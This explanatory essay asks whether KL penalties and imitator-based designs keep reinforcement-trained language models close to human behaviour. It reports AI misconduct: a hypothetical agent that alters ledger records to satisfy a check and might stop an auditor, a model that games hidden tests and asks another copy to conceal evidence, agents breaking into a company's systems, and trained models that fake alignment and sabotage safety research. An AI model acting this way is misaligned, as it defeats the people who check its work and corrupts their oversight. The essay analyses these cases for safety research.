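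Lengthening the conversations to 512 tokens while keeping the same total budget halved the divergence allowed per token. Even so, the share of empty responses stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the agent switched to silence.

The results come from three runs with a budget of 20 nats and three with a budget of 10. The researchers discarded a fourth run with 10 nats because its agent earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is defensible when the question is what a well-optimised agent does, but the low reward in that run shows that training did not reliably find a high-reward strategy at the lower budget.

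Cohen and colleagues connect the experiment to the missing triangle inequality by arguing that the agent is further from the human data than from the model. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. They find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even that proportion of real conversations.

However, they did not measure how common silent teachers are in Mixtral's training data, which may include blank forms and broken transcripts with one empty turn after another. Mixtral may have overestimated how often teachers are silent, or it may have correctly learned that empty templates are common on web pages. Either way, its predictions included an unhelpful pattern that the reward could amplify.

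Cohen and colleagues say the experiment does not confirm their whole argument. One step is that policies with nearly the highest possible reward have short descriptions, since "maximise this score" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for a different reason, so the experiment doesn't test this step. They also consider both Mixtral and their training too weak to test the theorem directly. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event, since it could earn more by falling silent almost immediately.

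### How much of this applies to real models

Cohen and colleagues regard Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, but no computer can carry it out exactly, which they name as the main limitation of their negative results. They also cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. If he is right, the theorem should become more relevant as language models get better at prediction.

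The fourth step of the proof is the hardest to apply to real models. After the event, the ideal imitator can predict what a reward-maximising agent will do because its hypotheses include the search program. Mixtral could easily predict that a silent teacher would stay silent. But a base model may be unable to predict an agent that plans better than it does, and then every unexpected move adds to the divergence. A scheme that needed a thousand decisions at one nat each would add 1,000 nats, rather than 139 nats once.

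A KL penalty on a current model may therefore restrain a complicated scheme much better than a simple bad habit. This is somewhat reassuring about plans to take over the world, but less so about the office agent. Altering a record every month is as repetitive as saying nothing, and the ledger soon contains enough examples for the base model to predict the next alteration. The penalty could also protect less as base models improve, because a better predictor needs less evidence to recognise and continue an unusual pattern.

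The theorem also doesn't prove that policies with nearly maximal reward are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work for that claim. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that when resources are limited, optimising only some of the things people care about can do unlimited damage to the rest. Alex Turner and others found in 2021 that optimal policies tend to seek power. Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an agent can make its long-term reward nearly certain only by controlling whatever might interfere with it, including people.

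How well this applies depends on the task. If the office agent's reward covers only one closing of the books, it can get the maximum by altering a record, which is fraud but not a catastrophe. If the reward covers decades, an auditor could eventually correct the books and replace the automatic check, so keeping the reward near its maximum might require stopping the auditor. Cohen and colleagues' worst case assumes that only unsafe strategies can keep the reward that high and that the agent can find them. If the reward accurately measured honest bookkeeping, a high score would be desirable.

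One commenter in the forum thread *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* is sceptical of the penalty for a simpler reason. They think it mostly prevents gibberish at the level of sentences and does little to constrain a model's long-term plans. A model could write long, elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating on its reward. This is only an intuition, but it does not depend on an ideal imitator or an unprecedented event.

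An online reply to the theorem raises a different problem. People often want AI to do things they couldn't do themselves. A person can recognise that malaria has been cured even if the cure involved steps no human would have thought of. Keeping an agent close to human behaviour could rule out those steps as well as the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues accept that any KL penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour may limit superhuman ability. They aim only for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

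### Why sampling can be safe when optimising is not

Cohen and Hutter, two of the theorem's four authors, also wrote the argument that a pure imitator is probably existentially safe. *AI Magazine* published it in November 2025, four months after the theorem appeared at a conference. The two papers seem to conflict. In answering Krueger, they dismiss as "curiously cumbersome" the hypothesis that people act like humans in most situations and optimally in a few special ones, but the theorem's proof depends on hypotheses of this kind.

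The papers are consistent because they concern different uses of the same probabilities. A hypothesis with a long description has a tiny weight. A pure imitator samples its actions, so it follows such a hypothesis with probability equal to that weight. Training an agent on reward instead shifts it away from the imitator's probabilities and toward whatever earns more reward, and the KL budget limits this shift much less than one might expect.

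The table compares the two for modifications of different lengths. It assumes that the modified hypotheses have exactly the minimum weight from the proof, and that the agent uses its whole budget of 10 nats to make the switch as likely as possible.

| Extra length of the modified hypothesis | Chance that a pure imitator switches | Highest chance within a budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 in a million | 76% |
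| 200 bits | about $6 \times 10^{-61}$ | 7% |
| 2,000 bits | about $10^{-602}$ | 0.7% |

As the description gets longer, the pure imitator's chance of switching falls exponentially, while the agent's falls roughly in proportion to the length. At 20 bits, even pure imitation would be a problem, because a billion episodes would include about a thousand switches. At 200 bits, if a billion copies each faced a billion such events, the chance of even one switch would be about $6 \times 10^{-43}$. But a rewarded agent with the same imitator as its base policy could switch once in every 14 lifetimes.

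Developers could therefore test an imitator for years, correctly conclude that it is safe to use as it is, and still have no evidence that it is safe to train with a reward. A behaviour with a probability of $6 \times 10^{-61}$ would not appear in any feasible number of samples. Developers would have to search for it deliberately, as the training will.

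## Imitators that abstain when they are unsure

A Bayesian imitator gives some probability to everything that any of its hypotheses predicts, and training with a reward can then amplify that probability. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a different base policy, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It estimates how likely a human is to take an action by using the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives, and it asks a person to decide when the hypotheses disagree.

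### The lowest plausible probability

At each decision, the imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by weight. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If the weights are 60%, 30%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and α is 1%, it keeps the first three and drops the last.

For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives. These probabilities add up to less than one if the hypotheses disagree, and the imitator uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose. Suppose two hypotheses about a clerk remain:

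| | Report the gap | Ask a colleague | Alter a record | Let the clerk decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Second hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Ordinary average, equal weights | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.15 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the first hypothesis is right, the clerk never alters a record and neither does the pessimistic imitator, but the ordinary imitator does so in 15% of closings. If the second hypothesis is right, the clerk alters a record in 30% of the decisions the pessimistic imitator passes on, or 9% of all closings, though the imitator still alters none itself.

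The imitator updates its weights only on the clerk's choices, so it avoids the mistake in the prize and frog example, where a model treated its own guess as evidence of what an expert knew.

The same rule handles the hypothesis that clerks start altering every record in January 2030. If α is small enough that the imitator keeps both this hypothesis and the one that clerks never alter records, no action in the first closing of 2030 has positive probability under both. The imitator therefore asks the clerk, whose answer rules out one of the two hypotheses.

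### A budget at least as strict as one against the human

Suppose the true description of the human is always among the hypotheses that the imitator keeps. The imitator's probability for an action is the lowest of a set that includes the human's, so it can't be higher than the human's. For any agent,

$$\sum_a \text{agent}(a) \ln \frac{\text{agent}(a)}{\text{imitator}(a)} \;\ge\; \sum_a \text{agent}(a) \ln \frac{\text{agent}(a)}{\text{human}(a)},$$

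because a smaller denominator makes each logarithm larger. The same inequality holds for whole sequences of actions. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the human, which Cohen and colleagues could not guarantee for an ordinary Bayesian imitator. If the human would never do something, no agent with a finite budget can do it either.

The proof requires that the imitator not overestimate the human's probabilities. The imitator can underestimate them by any amount, but it will then ask the human more often.

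The true description stays in the set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000, this probability is at least 99%.

Like a KL budget, the guarantee is also weak for acts that are rare but possible, so the method works best at preventing acts that people never do.

An agent with such a budget must also be able to hand over decisions. In the table, the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.7, so an agent that always chose for itself would use at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, on each such decision. Twenty-eight of these decisions would use up almost all of a 10-nat budget. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving a score of zero to any sequence that stops because nobody acts, which encourages the agent to act whenever its budget allows.

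### How often it asks

If the imitator asked about everything, it would be perfectly safe and save nobody any work. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that its requests become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate forever, but it may never stop completely. For example, the probability of asking could fall as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The imitator would then make about 2,000 requests in its first million decisions and about 63,000 in its first billion.

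The bound is too loose to plan with. With three actions and the values of $w$ and α above, the right-hand side is about $7 \times 10^{19}$. The imitator could ask the demonstrator 30% of the time over more than $10^{21}$ decisions without violating the bound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the bound's dependence on $w$ a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest having the demonstrator make every decision at first, which usually raises the weight of the true hypothesis.

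In a small simulation, the imitator did much better than the bound. It recommended types of restaurant for three demanding clients of a travel agency, who would each quit once the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses and ran for 32,768 steps, most of which needed no recommendation. It asked for help an average of 487 times per run over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. But the true demonstrator was always one of the hypotheses, and the program could calculate all their weights exactly.

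Unlike DAgger and most other methods with proven guarantees, this one doesn't require the task to restart after a mistake. That matters for work such as dealing with clients, since nobody can reset a damaged relationship. Another theorem limits how likely the imitator is to cause an event that the human would almost never cause, provided the world responds in the same way to both. An auditor who checked only the agent's entries, for example, would break that condition. The limit is also very weak. With the values above, it is uninformative for a run of 1,000 decisions unless the human's probability of causing the event is below about $e^{-400{,}000{,}000}$.

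### What stands in the way

The imitator as defined considers every program that could describe a person, so it cannot be computed exactly. Restricting it to programs that run quickly makes it computable in principle, but far from practical. Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a base policy for a language model because no one had found a practical way to approximate it.

The assumption that one hypothesis describes the human exactly is also unrealistic, since records leave out some of what a clerk knows. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think a good approximation would plausibly be enough, but they haven't proved it. Developers must choose α without knowing the weight of the true hypothesis. The imitator may discard that hypothesis if α is too high, and will ask about far-fetched possibilities if α is very low.

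Someone also has to be available to answer when the imitator abstains. The office agent may need a decision at three in the morning at the end of the month, and a clerk who has never seen the situation may answer badly. As with any strict KL penalty, the agent also loses useful methods that no clerk would try, because the imitator assigns them zero probability.

The obvious approximation is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. EnsembleDAgger (2019) hands control to the demonstrator when its networks disagree enough, and its developers found that this made the imitator more robust. Research on when a machine should ask for help still draws on this method, including *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026).

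An ensemble provides the guarantee only if, for each action, at least one network gives a probability no higher than the human's. Suppose ten networks learn from the same ledgers and all assign a probability of one in 1,000 to altering a record, although the clerk never does it. The lowest probability is still one in 1,000, so a budget of 7 nats would again let an agent alter every record. The networks would also agree, so the imitator would have no reason to ask. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities.

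### Predicting without imitating

Yoshua Bengio, who proved the KL-budget theorem with Cohen, Hutter and Stuart Russell, is also pursuing a more radical alternative. His nonprofit, LawZero, aims to build a "Scientist AI" that predicts what is true without imitating anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the aim is to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

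*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. If a clerk's email says that the accounts balance, the training data record only that the clerk wrote this. The claim that the accounts balance is treated as a separate, unobserved statement, and its truth is one possible explanation for the email. Another is that the clerk was hiding a discrepancy. A user can then ask the Predictor whether the accounts balance, instead of asking what a clerk would say about them.

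A second component, the Explainer, proposes such unobserved statements. The Predictor can answer directly or average over the Explainer's proposals, weighting each by its probability. Training penalises inconsistencies between these probabilities.

Training must also never favour a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers can't even choose between two versions by which one forecast better after release, because a system can improve its forecasts by influencing events. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, treating those answers as interventions. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, as a prediction of a bank run might be, separate, auditable code chooses between them.

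That code also uses the Predictor to determine when to abstain. It estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without releasing an answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 1%, for example, adds 2.3 to the log-odds. The pessimistic imitator instead abstains when its hypotheses disagree, even about harmless choices.

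Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm beyond a set limit despite these checks:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short if we assume such a $C$ exists, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking both numbers are small.

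Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, since the theorem does not assume independence.

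Real mistakes might be far from independent. A single rule, such as approving any reply that sounds sympathetic, could produce all 10,000 of them. In the earlier example, a harmful modification 200 bits long had a weight of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which is far larger than $10^{-20{,}000}$. Even that weight is negligible if nothing selects for the modification, so much of the argument depends on the ban on rewarding consequences.

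The argument also doesn't cover misuse, hostile inputs, agents built on top of the Predictor, or harm from a single honest mistake, such as wrongly approving one false payment. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for converting the training data but don't give a finished method. They also acknowledge that the network might contain knowledge it can't put into words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepted that the system might withhold what it knows but argued that it would not lie.

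An outside test suggests that some ordinary language models already have part of the consistency that the Predictor needs. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of a claim and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. For example, if a source is equally likely to be careful or careless, and its claim is 90% likely to be true if it is careful and 30% if it is careless, the direct answer should be 60%. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, even when Potash reworded the questions.

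The comparison used only 90 problems and did not test a Scientist AI. In every model tested, larger inconsistencies tended to go with larger errors, so an agent could treat a large inconsistency as a sign that it should ask for help. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong, as the ensemble of ten networks was.

Some critics doubt that a predictor without goals is a meaningful category. A commenter in the forum thread on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* imagines a model that classifies chess moves by quality. The same model becomes a chess player, unchanged, as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves. This is a good objection to the claim that a whole system is safe because one part of it only predicts. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the Predictor would have no motive to slant its answers, because that claim is about how developers train it.

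In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that people are demanding and building agents with goals, and he proposed using the Predictor to monitor them in the short term. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the same role, in which the Predictor would block actions it rates as too risky. It could screen the office agent's entries before they reach the ledger. But if developers keep rewarding the agent while the Predictor screens its work, any false entry that the Predictor approves will earn the reward, and training will make such entries more common.

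## What reinforcement learning has done to imitated behaviour so far

Developers build most current agents from ordinary base models, without an imitator that abstains or a Predictor that screens each action. How closely such an agent still resembles the people in its training data depends on how much reinforcement learning has changed it. Developers of open models publish enough about their methods to give a partial answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose these details, including whether they use a KL penalty, so evidence about their agents comes mainly from how those agents behave.

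### The KL penalty in recent recipes

Most published recipes for reasoning models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program scores them. The optimiser then makes the tokens in answers that score above the group's average more probable and those in answers that score below it less probable. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty for departing from a reference model.

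The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept this penalty when it trained R1-Zero, an influential early reasoning model, but gave it a weight of only 0.001 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula for the best policy under a penalty would then let an act become up to $e^{1000}$ times as likely as before, which is no limit in practice. This is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model it was training.

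Replacing the reference changes what the penalty can limit. Suppose training reaches the best policy before each replacement. Each round then multiplies the previous policy by the same factor, $e^{r(x)/\lambda}$, so after $m$ rounds

$$\pi_m(x) \propto \text{base}(x)\, e^{m\, r(x)/\lambda}.$$

Training for $m$ rounds would give the same result as a single round with a penalty $m$ times weaker. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds. In the earlier accounts example, the agent altered records 0.2% of the time with a λ of 1. After 26 rounds at the same λ, it would alter them 99.8% of the time. Real training may stop well short of the best policy in each round, but this kind of penalty only slows the model's drift from its base and doesn't limit how far it can go.

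Other developers dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe that later projects often use as a starting point, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can diverge far from its initial state anyway. The French company Mistral also dropped it in *Magistral* (2025), saying that the model "diverges substantially regardless" under GRPO and that the penalty isn't worth the computation needed to run a second copy of the model to calculate it.

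These are arguments about performance and cost. *DAPO* does address reward hacking by scoring answers with a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model. That helps with mathematics, where it is hard to fake a correct answer. But the automatic check on the office agent's accounts is also a fixed rule, and the agent can satisfy it by altering a record.

Without the penalty, GRPO still uses clipping to limit how much each batch of answers changes the model. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction since the model generated the answer, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective. Mistral set that fraction at 26% to 28%. But the next batch starts from the new probability, so at 28% per batch, an action could go from one in 1,000 to near certainty in 28 batches.

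Some recent training methods still penalise a model for departing from a reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes this penalty and corrects a bias in how GRPO estimates it, but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Two recipes for training agents that use tools, *ArenaRL* (2026) and *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), also include it. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO without the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues report that the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model moved gradually further from its reference throughout reinforcement learning.

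A KL term also doesn't necessarily connect an agent to human text. In one set of experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch and penalised them for departing from their own recent behaviour. Without that penalty, GRPO's performance got worse during training when the only reward came at the end of a task. The penalty kept training stable, although there was no imitator of human text for the models to stay close to.

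*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a KL term that could even spread a bad habit. DeepSeek first trains a separate expert model for each of several domains, using reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{expert}_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight given to each expert. If an accounting expert had learned to alter records, this term would pull the final model towards altering them too.

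Developers have mixed incentives to keep the original penalty. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small Qwen model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it on a set of mathematics tests. *APO* (2025) reports a clearer trade-off in a model that also handles images. Without the penalty, the model learned to reason faster, but its reasoning later declined and it did worse on general tests. These comparisons measure ability, not whether the penalty prevents misconduct.

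Cohen and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail to keep an agent close to the humans it imitates. Several published training recipes use no KL penalty, so if the resulting agents stay close to human behaviour, something else must be the cause.

### Why a rewarded model may stay close anyway

Reinforcement learning itself may help a model keep the abilities it already has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which they ran without a KL penalty. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained with GRPO lost much less of their ability on unrelated tests.

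How much the models forgot their old abilities depended closely on the KL divergence between the original and trained versions, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. A model trained with rewards learns from its own answers, so the training mostly reinforces things it already does sometimes. Supervised training pulls the model towards whatever answers someone supplies, even if they are very unlike its own. Lambert adds that supervised training pushes a model to cover the whole range of those answers, which can disrupt what it knew before.

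In the image experiment, a network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. Reinforcement learning let the network keep whichever correct labels it already favoured, while supervised training made it learn an arbitrary set. When the researchers instead chose the correct labels that required the smallest change, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

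Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training does, but a long run could still change it a lot, so their result is compatible with Mistral's remark about substantial divergence. Mistral also reports that its model kept or improved its ability to follow instructions, call functions and understand images, although the training used only text. Reinforcement learning can apparently change a model's reasoning considerably with little loss of its other abilities.

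The tendency to stay close to the original policy helps safety only to a limited extent. Among the policies that earn the reward, training favours one near the original, whether or not it is honest. If altering a record is the only way to make the totals agree every time, the nearest policy with a perfect score alters a record whenever the totals differ.

A serious change in behaviour could also produce only a small measured divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues put the original model first in the KL divergence, which gives little weight to acts that model rarely commits. Raising the probability of an act from one in a billion to one in ten would add only about 0.1 nats. With the trained model first, as in the usual KL penalty, the same change would add about 1.7 nats. The Psych-201 finding that post-training makes models slightly less human-like is an average over everyday choices, so it could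 also hide a serious change in rare acts.

### Old abilities or new ones

If reward only made existing behaviour more frequent, developers could in principle find an agent's future misconduct by studying its base model. DeepSeek's results show why it is hard to settle whether reward does more than this. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. They skipped the usual supervised stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Yet they also conclude that the base model already had substantial potential for the kind of reasoning R1-Zero showed.

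Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. The following invented example has two problems:

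| | Success per attempt, first problem | Success per attempt, second problem | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but their starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of practice problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

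The base models' success doesn't seem to be due to lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

They also measured how predictable a trained model's solutions were to its base model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low for text to which a model assigns high probability. On two competition problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's most typical solutions. Training had apparently made the model more consistently use lines of reasoning that were already likely in the base model.

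Imitation expanded the range of problems a model could solve more than reward did. A model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Reinforcement learning still narrowed the base model's range when a weak KL penalty was added. The penalty left the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) about the same but made the share solved within 128 attempts (pass@128) much lower.

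NVIDIA's ProRL project reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Its researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, using a KL penalty and occasionally replacing the reference model. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can give a model abilities that its base model lacks, but the question is still disputed.

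Evidence from other kinds of training is also mixed on how much post-training only brings out abilities a model already has, and Marks and colleagues consider the question poorly understood. They cite an experiment by Donoway and others in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. They also cite work in which language models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pre-training text.

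Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to be able to do something. The model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability, so with enough attempts it could produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

Training samples far more answers than a tester who draws 1,024 from the model. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers at each of its 10,400 training steps, more than 5 million in total. If a trick appears in one answer in a million, the tester has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Over 5 million answers, it would appear about five times even if its probability never rose, and training would make it more likely each time it earned a reward.

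An agent can also learn a long scheme in stages. If the first step is rewarded, training makes that step common, and the agent then has many more chances to find the second by chance. Yue and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned nothing new partly because the models answered in a single turn, without interacting with an environment over many steps. The office agent would interact in this way, so their result is weaker evidence about it than about a model that solves mathematics problems.

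### Cheating for the reward

When a trained agent does something that people would seldom do, the reward may have selected a human vice that the base model had already learned, such as cheating in an exam, or the agent may have learned a new strategy by trial and error. Choosing a better character for the agent might remove a vice, but it may do little about a new strategy, because no character in the training data uses it.

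In the clearest recent example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counted a strategy as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or if the task disallowed it. In one task, the model revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

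The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
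|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is well beyond the range its tasks can measure, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. METR also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

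Both explanations fit these results. Programmers sometimes write code that passes a test without doing the job, and security researchers break into test systems for practice, so the base model's training text probably included examples of each. But few people hired to write software would attack the hidden tests so often. Even if the model learned the behaviour from human text, the reward may have made it this frequent.

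METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. Concealment is some evidence for the human explanation, because people who cheat usually try to hide it. But trial and error would also produce concealment if hidden cheating earned more reward than obvious cheating.

Two tests could help separate the explanations. OpenAI could run the base model on the same tasks thousands of times, with enough examples in the prompt for it to use the tools, and count how often it tries the same exploits. It could also measure the base model's perplexity on the trained model's exploits, as Yue and colleagues did with mathematical solutions. If the base model occasionally cheated and its perplexity on the exploits was low, selection would be the better explanation. Exploits that appeared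 only late in training and had very high perplexity under the base model would suggest a new strategy.

METR is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. It credits OpenAI for monitoring the model's internal use and for not training against its written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

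Other misconduct looks more plainly human. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, tasked with running a business for maximum profit, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Real businesspeople do both, so a model that imitates them could too, even without reinforcement learning. Running the same simulation with the base model and with versions saved during training would show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

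In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the month before. Human hackers also break into companies, so the break-in alone doesn't favour either imitation or reinforcement learning as the explanation. Records of how often earlier versions of the agents attempted similar acts would be better evidence.

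### How cheating can spread

Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In a 2025 study of what it called natural emergent misalignment, Anthropic gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also developed other bad behaviours that training had not rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage AI safety research.

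After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

The researchers had supplied the cheating methods, so the model did not discover them on its own. The wider misconduct fits the persona account, as does the emergent misalignment that followed training on insecure code.

An inoculation experiment supports this interpretation. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating but showed much less of the other misconduct. Marks and colleagues compare training with this permission to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

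The study doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose tasks they knew the model could exploit and told it how. A stronger test would start with a model that knew none of the tricks and let it find them. If misconduct spread just as far after the model discovered a trick with no human equivalent, the persona account would need another explanation for the spread.

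### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

Reinforcement learning also changes the text that models write while they work. R1-Zero learned to write much longer reasoning and to check its own steps, often beginning a correction with "wait". People do this too when they work through a problem. But R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, and Mistral's early experiments often produced text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

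The reward depended on the answer and its format, so nothing required the reasoning to stay in one language. To make the reasoning readable, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of its words in the intended language. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and gave a bonus of 0.1 when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. Both methods worked, though DeepSeek's slightly reduced the model's performance.

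Mixing languages may be a human habit that the reward no longer discouraged. Bilingual people also switch languages, and DeepSeek connects the problem to its base model's training on mostly English and Chinese text. Alternatively, mixed text may have become a slightly more effective way for the model to work, since performance fell slightly when the reward also favoured consistent language. That drop is weak evidence, because adding any second goal to the reward can reduce success at the first.

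Researchers could test this by translating the mixed reasoning into plain English partway through a problem and letting the model continue. If the model reached the right answer as often as before, the mixture was probably only a matter of style. If its accuracy fell, but did not fall after a fluent translation of its own English reasoning, the mixed text probably contained information that the translation lost.

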